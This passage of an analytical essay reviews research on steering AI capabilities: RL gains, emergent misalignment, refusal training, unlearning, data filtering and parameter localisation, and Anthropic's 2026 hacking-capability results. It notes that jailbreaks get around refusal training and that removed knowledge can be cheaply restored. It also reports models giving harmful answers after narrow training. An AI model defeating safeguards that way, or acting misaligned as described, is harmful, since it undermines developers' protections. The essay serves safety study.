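Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The tuned models scored higher when given one try per problem. Given tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every test. In one training run, the single-try score rose from 26.1% to 42.5%,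 while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 tries steadily fell.

The researchers read through the base model's working on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They concluded that the training had made good reasoning more frequent without adding any new kind. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend what a model could solve. A small model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model however many tries the two were given.

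*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect such a trade-off. It treats reinforcement learning as moving probability among solution strategies that many problems share. The probabilities must add up to one, so more weight on some strategies means less on others. The paper proves that once strategies have specialised, any update that raises the average single-try score must lower the success rate on some problem. The proof applies to training that redistributes weight among existing strategies and leaves open whether training can build a new one.

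Measurement is also harder than the simple example suggests. Base models tend to write longer and less disciplined answers, so a tight length limit cuts more of them off. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) warns that this truncation alone can make a base model falsely appear to overtake its tuned version, or hide a case where it really does.

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained models for much longer. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises its argument as the claim that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with a great many tries. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), those gains came on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, where the base model did poorly. The same paper reports a clearer case, in which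 a 4-billion-parameter model could not fully solve any puzzle in one artificial family within 128 tries, but solved the whole family after several stages of reinforcement learning.

### Why the experiments disagreed

Nobody knows exactly what was in the pretraining data of most models, so an ability that looks new may have been in the data, but rarely. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by controlling all the training data. They pretrained small models on artificial word problems that took between two and ten arithmetic operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths.

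On problems of two to ten operations, the training raised single-try success but not success within 128 tries, as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only some of the time, produced real gains, including on problems of 15 to 20 operations that it had almost never solved. Training helped when the tasks left room for improvement but the model could still solve them occasionally, as expected from the arithmetic of groups. For the same computing budget, the researchers got even better results on the hardest problems by first giving the model a round of ordinary next-word training on problems at this level of difficulty.

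Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of symbols one step at a time, for example by replacing "dff" with "b". They then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the space allowed. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model failed every problem even with 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 tries, because it had learned to merge several steps into one. Nobody had shown it these shortcuts, and the reward depended only on the format and the final answer.

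The shortcuts still depended on pretraining. The researchers pretrained another model on data with a similar proportion of simplifying steps but fewer of them in a row, and it didn't develop the shortcuts nearly as well. They also tried a simpler method, training a model to imitate its own successful answers. The model copied whatever those answers contained, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures, so it discouraged most of the invalid steps and kept more of the useful ones.

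Two papers from November 2026 describe limits of reinforcement learning. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes small models that could reliably perform every basic step but never happened to produce a complete solution during training, and so could fail to improve. A modest number of examples that combined the steps was enough for the training to start working. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) starts with a model that has no ability in a small programming language. It reports that reinforcement learning maintained the ability to combine steps but didn't create it. The model gained that ability only from earlier examples that could not be solved by a shallower method.

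Together, these experiments favour a middle position, in which reinforcement learning can build a new procedure out of parts the model already has, if the model sometimes gets far enough to earn a reward. When parts are missing, developers can often supply them with examples. Whether reinforcement learning elicits existing capabilities or creates new ones matters for theories of how models learn, but less for steering. A developer that raises a model's success rate from 5% to 90% makes it worth more to customers even if the training created no new capability.

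Base models also seem to have plenty of ability left to elicit. Yue and colleagues tried six versions of reinforcement learning, and with each one, the tuned model's score on one try was more than 40 points below the base model's score when it had 256 tries.

### How far gains spread

A developer that trains a model on one subject may accidentally improve it at others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open models that had become good at mathematics through reasoning training. Some had also improved at other tasks, including scientific questions, programming, planning, ordinary conversation and following instructions, but others had not. This is evidence against a single ability underlying all these tasks, because the gains should then have spread every time.

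Transfer can fail even within a subject. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports training models on separate programming skills and then testing them on tasks that combine those skills. The training often improved the separate skills but did not reliably help with the combined tasks. Training on the combined tasks worked better because it exposed the models to both the skills and how they interact.

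A small amount of exposure to a setting during pretraining can make a large difference to whether a model's skill later carries over to it. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models mainly on arithmetic problems set in one kind of story, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of problems from that setting and a second one. The skill did not carry over to the second setting when it had made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. At 1%, the skill carried over even to problems with 20 operations, although all the pretraining examples in the second setting had been of the simplest kind.

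This complicates any plan to strengthen one capability in isolation. Pretraining data from the internet covers almost everything at least a little, so a general model starts with some exposure to most kinds of work, and skills it gains in one kind can spread to others. They are most likely to spread between tasks that share a structure. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to simplify logic circuits. On seven of nine test circuits, it correctly applied a rule that the training had never required but that closely resembled others it had learned. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's claim that better programmers make better hackers is plausible, since finding a flaw in a program and fixing one involve many of the same steps.

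### Side effects on conduct

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a chat model to write code with security holes, and it began giving harmful answers in conversations that weren't about code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. "Emergent" has its broad sense here, since nobody specified the harmful answers, and "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users want.

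In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. They tried different learning schedules but found no good example of one that taught the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere. The training had shifted the models' internal activity in fairly similar ways for the narrow task and for unrelated questions, which may be why the damage spread. The researchers could also use a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict which answers would get worse.

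These findings show that a developer can't assume training will change only the behavior it targets. Training adjusts parameters that the model also uses for other things, so a company that improves one skill has to retest the rest of the model. The findings concern harmful training examples, however, and give no reason to expect that a model trained on bookkeeping will behave harmfully.

### How selective, and at what cost?

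Developers can raise a chosen capability much more than the others if they have a way to grade it and the model succeeds often enough to learn. This counts against a strict version of the claim that developers can't raise or lower a chosen capability by much, but only the part about raising, because removing a capability is a different problem. Selective training is still imprecise. Related skills may improve along with the chosen one, the model may stop finding some solutions it used to find, and its behavior may shift. Developers can measure these effects afterwards more easily than they can predict them.

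Cost also limits how selective developers can be. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised data, including practice tasks for particular industries, and regards this as better evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a company might buy such data even if the gains spread widely. But if the contingent view is roughly right, then "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for", as Epoch AI puts it, and a company's training budget is already a means of steering. Companies will tend to spend it where customers pay most and grading is cheap. Software meets both conditions, but it is much less clear whether anyone can grade a model on how well it helps a person.

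Specialised training also works better on a model that is already capable. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments with models that learned chess from records of human games and then practised on puzzles through reinforcement learning. Models with longer pretraining improved faster and reached higher scores, both in chess and in a further test on mathematics. A developer that cut back on general pretraining to limit unwanted capabilities would therefore probably need more specialised training to produce the ones it wanted, and might get weaker versions of them.

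## Can a capability be removed from a model or kept out of it?

Developers mostly try to remove capabilities for safety reasons. They want a model that can teach biology without helping anyone make a biological weapon, so nearly all the experiments concern dangerous knowledge or harmless stand-ins for it. A company that wanted to limit its model's effect on jobs would have to use the same methods. Refusal training changes only how the model responds to certain requests. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose specific knowledge or a specific capability. Data filtering leaves material out of the training data so that the capability doesn't form. Localisation concentrates the capability in a few parameters that the developer can later delete.

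### Training a model to refuse

A developer can teach a model to refuse by showing it examples of requests it should decline, each followed by a refusal, or by rewarding it for declining during reinforcement learning. This training adjusts the parameters until a refusal becomes the most probable reply to such a request. It takes little compute and works on a finished model. It should do little damage to nearby abilities, but the model may start declining requests it should help with. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that refusal training and safeguard classifiers are hard to make robust without worsening performance on harmless requests.

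The capability itself stays in the model. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that further training rarely changed a model's existing abilities. Instead, the model learned a thin "wrapper" on top of them, which made them appear to have changed. When the researchers then trained the model on a task where a hidden ability was useful, the ability came back after only a few parameter updates. A business could therefore accidentally strip off a safety wrapper while adapting a model to an unrelated purpose.

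People can also get around refusal training without retraining the model, by using a jailbreak, which is a request worded so that it doesn't trigger a refusal. If a capability means what a model can do when prompted well, refusal training doesn't reduce it. The training only restricts how the capability is used, and the restriction holds only as long as nobody works hard to get around it.

### Unlearning

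Unlearning tries to change what the model knows. One common version partly reverses ordinary training. The program adjusts the parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

α × (penalty on text to keep) − (penalty on text to forget)

Because of the minus sign, the model gets worse at predicting the text it should forget, while the other term preserves its other abilities. The number α sets the balance between the two terms, and if the developer sets it too low, the model loses general ability as well. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning methods, warns that methods which alter parameters can badly degrade a model in this way. Other methods leave the parameters unchanged and intervene while the model runs. These preserve general ability, but may only hide the knowledge without removing it.

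Much of this research uses WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test that Li and colleagues released in 2024. Its questions cover topics that are close to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless in themselves. Li and colleagues also introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a method that pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern when it reads hazardous text and keeps that activity as it was when it reads harmless text. WMDP scores drop, and most other scores change little.

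A low test score after unlearning doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made a model with 8 billion parameters unlearn facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of different twentieth-century events. Then they retrained it on some of the facts and tested it on the rest. If unlearning had erased the facts, relearning some of them would not have helped with the others. But whichever unlearning method they used, the model regained at least 88% of its original accuracy on questions it had not seen again. The questions were multiple-choice, but guessing would account for far less than 88%, so unlearning had hidden most of the knowledge rather than erased it.

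That result applies to unlearning that lowered the model's accuracy on the facts it was meant to keep by no more than 5%. Newer work has not overturned it. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), a small amount of data can restore unlearned knowledge, and researchers have seen it return even after training on harmless, apparently unrelated text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the limitations of existing methods as fundamental.

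Deeb and Roger's version of WMDP left out questions that tested skills, so their finding is about facts. There is less evidence about unlearning skills. *Reveal and Release* (2025) reports an attempt to make a model unlearn programming while keeping its ability in mathematics. The model's score on a demanding set of short programming problems fell to zero, and it could still do the mathematics. This is striking because earlier research had found that the two kinds of task use overlapping parts of a model. It shows that a developer can suppress one skill while preserving a closely related one. But the model would also score zero if its programming ability were only hidden, so the result doesn't show that the ability is gone.

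How much unlearning damages nearby abilities probably depends on how the model has organised them. Earlier studies tested this by changing the data or the unlearning method. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept both the same and compared models trained to differ in how much internal structure was shared between the knowledge being removed and the knowledge being kept. Unlearning did more collateral damage in models with more shared structure. The training may also have changed the models in other ways, so the evidence isn't conclusive, but it suggests that developers could reduce the damage by preparing for unlearning during training.

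### Leaving material out of the training data

The main attraction of data filtering is that a model can't revive something it never learned. In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology words, or 8 to 9% of all documents. A less strict version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

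The researchers had to fix the biology part of WMDP because a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer. On a version where the model couldn't compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then trained the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards, but it didn't teach the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

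The filter failed when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. They lacked the facts but could still read a passage and use it. Many models can now search the web, so this is a serious limitation for any fact that a search can find.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's lead over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on harmless tests didn't fall significantly. When the researchers filtered more aggressively, they mainly harmed the model's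 performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

Filters can also work on individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about hydroponic farming mentions salmonella in one sentence, a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered tokens to try to remove a model's medical capability while protecting its capability in biology, a neighbouring field. A small classifier marked the medical tokens, and the training program ignored the model's predictions of those tokens. In one version, it also replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

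The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters. When it was trained with the medical tokens replaced, it predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering out whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of only about 30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. They did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects. When asked health questions in a chat, they still used medical words but rarely made sense, producing statements such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

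The finer filter was also harder to reverse. Restoring the medical ability it had removed took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU. With the document filter, it took only 1.5 times as much, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues had found with their filter. How well filtering resists reversal evidently depends on the filter and the test.

### Larger models and cheap repairs

In experiments so far, filtering has had more effect on larger models, although one might expect them to fill in the gaps by themselves. Rathi and Radford found this trend in models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, saw it continue up to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues suspect that a small model improves on any subject mainly by getting better at language in general, which it can learn from other text.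 On this account, a larger model is already good at language and gains more from material on the subject itself, which the filtered model never sees.

The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford say that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that filtering misses, or from a handful supplied by a search tool. The largest model in any of these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues say that their models are weaker than other open models of that size.

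Reversing a filter is also cheap in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that predict missing parts of proteins, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Leaving all viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Training on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance for no more than about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

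Both estimates assume that somebody already has the right data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting it may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The difficulty of getting data is a reasonable defence for weapons, but a filter would not stop someone who has plenty of data on the subject.

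Developers already use filtering for safety. OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for an open-weight model, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o (Fortune, 2025). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts filtering among the most durable defences available for such models, but adds that researchers don't yet know which training content leads to which capabilities. This is a serious problem for filtering out a skill, but it hardly matters for a list of pathogens, because the relevant documents are fairly obvious.

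### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Filtering has two practical drawbacks. It depends on correct labels, and it gives the developer one model with a fixed set of abilities. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud and colleagues proposed training on all the data while controlling where in the network the learning is stored. In ordinary training, every piece of text can change every parameter. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes depending on what the text is about, so that chosen material changes only a chosen part of the network.

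In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and tested it on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology. When the model trained on a biology article, only the reserved parameters could change. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set these parameters to zero, which removed much of the model's knowledge of biology.

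They compared four ways of removing biology by how much text it took to bring the model back to an ordinary model's level.

| Method | Tokens of biology text needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved parameters | 92 million |

The deletion's effect lasted as long as that of the strictest filter, but the model kept some of its knowledge of medicine and chemistry. The deletion reduced general performance by about as much as training with 5 or 6% less computation would.

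Localisation is also more robust to labelling mistakes. Shilov and colleagues trained another model on stories in English and Spanish, intending to remove its Spanish, and deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the parameters reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens. Once the reserved parameters had become good at Spanish, they seem to have absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled text too.

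Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module could be turned on or off, so one training run produced 16 possible versions of the model. A company could offer the virology module to a vetted laboratory and leave it out for everyone else. The method removed about as much capability as filtering did, with a fifth of the training compute needed for five separately filtered models. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says it has not applied the method to any of its production models and may never do so.

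### Why facts are easier to keep out than skills

A model cannot work out from general principles what year the World Health Organization began, so a developer can keep the date out of the model by deleting every text that gives it. But if the developer deleted every ledger and accounting textbook, the model would still learn to add from physics homework, football results and recipes. To prevent that, the developer would have to delete arithmetic wherever it occurs, which would make the model bad at everything that involves numbers.

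There is some direct evidence for this difference. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) ranked 5 million training documents by how much they influenced two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. Individual documents influenced the reasoning answers much less than the factual ones. Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematical problem tended to influence answers to others of the same type. This suggests that the models had learned a procedure from many examples, which would leave no small set of documents for a filter to remove.

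A model's general ability also extends to subjects it wasn't trained on. As Maiwald and colleagues made their protein models larger, ordinary models got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and models trained without viral proteins still got 36% of that improvement. Roland and colleagues tried to remove single topics from a model trained on children's stories by switching off modules. With the module for stories about deadlines off, the model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model does about 61% of the way through its training. This is unsurprising, since writing a story about a deadline mostly takes the same skills as writing any other story.

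A classifier can only approximate what the developer wants to remove. Rathi and Radford point out that an ideal filter would find whatever text improves medical capability, but theirs finds text related to medical knowledge, which only partly overlaps with it. OpenAI meant to train GPT-2, an early model, on English, but it picked up some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents.

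Yet medicine is surely a skill as well as a collection of facts, and Rathi and Radford's filter brought scores down to chance on exams that included questions modelled on clinical cases. This is probably because diagnosis depends on many facts that rarely appear outside medical writing, and a model can't reason its way to a diagnosis without them. So a developer can keep a skill out of a model if it depends heavily on specialised facts, at least until somebody puts those facts in the prompt.

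The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. This is because a classifier can find a broad field such as virology by its vocabulary and journals, while a behaviour such as rudeness can turn up in any kind of text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents, but not tendencies such as producing toxic language, which require no precise knowledge.

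*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering data can limit harmful capabilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to defending computers. Another open question in the paper is whether a model could develop such capabilities from data that passed every filter.

### Could a developer filter out bookkeeping?

A company might want a model that can help a bookkeeper but can't do the bookkeeping. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether such a model can be built, so the answer has to come from what the work involves.

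| Part of the work | What it takes | Where a model learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading amounts and dates from invoices | Understanding documents | Forms, letters and reports of all kinds |
| Choosing which accounts to debit and credit | Accounting conventions | Textbooks and professional guidance |
| Matching the books to the bank statement | Arithmetic and comparing records | Mathematics, science and code |
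| Noticing an entry that looks wrong | All of these, plus common sense | Almost everywhere |

Only the conventions belong mainly to accounting, so a filter could realistically target only them. For example, if a firm pays $1,200 in January for a year's insurance, the convention is to record the payment first as something the firm owns, a prepaid expense, and then count $100 of it as a cost each month. A model that had never been trained on this convention might record the whole $1,200 as a January cost, overstating that month's costs by $1,100.

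The same gap would make the model a poor assistant. A bookkeeper who asked why January looked so expensive would need a model that knew about prepaid expenses. A model can't check an entry without knowing the right one, or explain a rule it doesn't know. A textbook chapter on prepaid expenses teaches a model both to do the work and to help someone else do it, so the developer can't label the chapter as teaching only one of these. Separate modules wouldn't help either, because an accounting module would switch both abilities on or off together. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when an unwanted capability overlaps substantially with a wanted one, there may be no method that separates them cleanly.

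The filter would do little to stop a determined employer. The firm could write its accounting rules into the model's standing instructions, and a model that can read and divide 1,200 by 12 could then follow them. O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness when they put the abstract in the prompt. The weakness is worse for bookkeeping than for weapons, because accounting rules are short and anyone can look them up.

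A firm that could train the model itself could restore a filtered subject such as accounting even more easily. Data for retraining a model on weapons is scarce, which helps protect a weapons filter, but every accountancy practice has years of ledgers and every library has the textbooks. If the computing time costs about $100, that is less than a few hours of a bookkeeper's wages. Larger models would cost more to retrain, and customers usually can't change the parameters of a closed model. But one software company could retrain an open-weight model once and sell it to thousands of firms.

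Economic steering doesn't need to be as secure as weapons control. A single person who recovers a recipe for a pathogen could cause a disaster, while a few firms that restore a bookkeeping skill would barely affect the number of bookkeepers. Even a refusal or a shallow form of unlearning might be good enough if most customers accepted the product's limits. But while hardly any of OpenAI's customers will miss hazardous biosecurity knowledge, many would pay for a model that can keep their books, and they could get one from a competitor.

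Unattended work needs much more reliability than supervised work, so a developer could in principle restrict a model to supervised work by limiting its reliability instead of its knowledge. But none of the methods here can do that selectively. A less reliable model would also give the bookkeeper more errors to find, and the customer could recover some of the reliability by running the model twice and comparing the answers.

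Evidence from small models suggests that a developer could weaken a model across a whole field that has its own specialised literature. Rathi and Radford's model without medicine is the closest example of a model with one profession removed. A company could presumably do something similar with tax law or pharmacology, though the model would also get somewhat worse at neighbouring subjects. This evidence counts against the premise that a developer can't lower a chosen capability by much. But a model without medicine can't help doctors any more than it can replace them. Filtering could steer AI away from an occupation, but it can't produce a model that helps people in that occupation and is unable to do any of their work.

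## What happened when Anthropic tried to hold back its models' hacking ability?

Most experiments on removing capabilities use small models that aren't sold commercially. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic tried to limit the ability of five of its large models to break into computers. It withheld one model from the public, tried to weaken the skill during the training of another, left hacking tasks out of the training of two more, and relied on safeguard classifiers for the fifth. It also published the models' scores on hacking tests, but these allow only a rough comparison because the models differ in many other ways and Anthropic doesn't disclose their sizes or the details of their training data.

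The tests cover two main skills. Finding a vulnerability means spotting a flaw in a program that somebody could misuse. Exploiting it means writing code that uses the flaw, for example to take control of the computer. People who repair software mostly need to find flaws, while an attacker also has to exploit them. Anthropic's testers worried most about exploitation, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026).

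### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. It explained in the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its testing, that it was withholding the model from general release largely because of its hacking skills. Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only.

The previous model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and also found it more capable than earlier models.

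Carlini and his colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities. They attributed the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which had also made the model much better at fixing flaws.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suspects that Mythos Preview was instead the first Claude model to get serious reinforcement learning on attacking and defending computers. He has no inside information and says he holds the opinion lightly. He argues that hacking suits this kind of training almost perfectly, because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than inventing one, and the web offers countless programs to practise on. He also notes that Mythos Preview's scores improved hugely in hacking, substantially in programming and less in most other areas. He thinks larger models bring broad but modest gains, and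 that a spike in one capability usually comes from training aimed at it.

Anthropic knows how it trained the model and Millidge doesn't, so its account deserves more weight. All-or-nothing scoring, which counts only complete exploits, may also explain part of the spike, but probably not all of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an outside review of the public evidence, found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, and an unclear practical gain in finding them.

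The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. Debugging and hacking share many steps, so Anthropic could have given its model most of the practice it needed for hacking by training it heavily on software, without any hacking tasks. Millidge himself thinks the model's hacking ability began with its earlier training in programming.

### An attempt to weaken the skill in training

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the public about a week later. It said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them more than its other capabilities, but it didn't say how.

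Opus 4.7's test scores are consistent with Anthropic having had some success. Anthropic reported that the model was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, but the figures collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026) show little change in hacking. Both models scored 96% on the Cybench security puzzles. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, the score fell from 74% to 73%. Opus 4.7 produced working Firefox exploits in 1.2% of attempts, up from 0.8% for Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview did so in 72%. If better programming always brought better hacking, these scores should have risen more.

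The rate of partial successes on the Firefox test did rise, from 22.8% for the previous model to 45.2% for Opus 4.7, although a later Anthropic run gave Opus 4.7 only 35.2%. The new model got further than its predecessor but seldom finished. It is also impossible to tell from these scores how much the experiment in training contributed, because that would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a second version trained in the same way except for the attempted reduction.

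The next model, Opus 4.8, improved more. It came out at the end of May, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, without safeguards, it reproduced 78.8% of the CyberGym flaws and completed 8.8% of the Firefox exploits. Anthropic described a simpler policy for this model, which was to avoid training on cyber tasks.

### Leaving out the practice

Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, is the best test of that policy. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) that it had again avoided cyber tasks, but that the model had still improved substantially at them because it had become more capable in general.

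Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives results for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June to a small number of trusted partners, with their safeguards switched off. In OSS-Fuzz, a test Anthropic developed, a model must find and exploit flaws in 228 open-source projects without hints. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, and awards up to 16 points for progress towards a complete exploit. CyScenarioBench simulates long operations with many dependent stages. The last column of the table shows the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed.

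| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any flaw found | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| ExploitBench, average points | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
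| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

By Anthropic's account, Opus 5 had no targeted training, yet it became about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. It remained behind at finishing exploits, though the size of the gap depends on the test. It still improved quickly at exploits, with a Firefox score six times that of a model less than two months older. This weakens Millidge's argument from the spike in Mythos Preview's scores, because a similar spike appeared in a model that reportedly had no such training.

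The AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated computer networks and judged the model about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview of attacking small, weakly secured ones. Opus 5 got all the way through a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts. On a better protected network, which no model has completed, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model. On average, though, it completed fewer steps there than the two Mythos models. The simulations have no active defenders, and their weaknesses include outdated software and reused passwords. Getting through them probably takes more persistence and planning than skill at writing new exploits, which would explain why Opus 5 did so well.

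The remaining gap in exploitation could come from the missing practice, or Opus 5 could be a slightly weaker model. Suppose that finding a flaw takes five steps and completing an exploit takes 40. A model that gets 97% of its steps right will find the flaw 86% of the time and complete the exploit 30% of the time. A model that gets 99% right will find the flaw 95% of the time and complete the exploit 67% of the time. The weaker model then looks nearly as good at finding flaws and much worse at exploiting them, although nobody has held back either skill. A result that Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 5* also fits the weaker-model explanation. On another test of exploitation, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with a six-hour one.

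Other results suggest that the weakness is more specific, since a generally weaker model should have trailed Mythos 5 more consistently. Opus 5 was as good as Mythos 5 at many other difficult tasks. In Anthropic's tests of AI research, Opus 5 made one training program 14 times faster, compared with 8 times for Mythos 5, though Mythos 5 did better at writing a compiler.

Mythos Preview's results make it harder to believe that a lack of practice explains Opus 5's weaker exploit writing. Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack either, yet that model completed 12 exploits on OSS-Fuzz, against four for Opus 5, and 70.8% of the exploits on the Firefox test, against 52.4%. Mythos Preview was no better at finding flaws, and found at least one in about 77% of the OSS-Fuzz targets. If neither model had practised hacking, practice can't explain the difference between them. Perhaps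 Mythos Preview is larger. Or perhaps "did not explicitly train", which Anthropic said of Mythos Preview in April, ruled out less than "intentionally avoided", which it said of Opus 5 in July, and some of Mythos Preview's programming tasks involved security. Anthropic has published too little about the training of either model to settle this.

General ability matters a great deal in hacking. Sonnet 5, a less capable Claude model than Opus 5, also wasn't optimised for hacking, and Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to its general capabilities. It solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges, about a tenth of Opus 5's score.

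Avoiding hacking tasks in training is also a much weaker measure than data filtering, which can leave a model without the relevant knowledge. Anthropic describes Opus 5's training data only in general terms, as a mixture of public web pages, other datasets and text written by other models, with some cleaning and filtering. It doesn't claim to have removed writing about computer security. The model had probably read a great deal about vulnerabilities but had no graded practice at using them. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a developer also kept the subject out of pretraining.

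### One model sold as two

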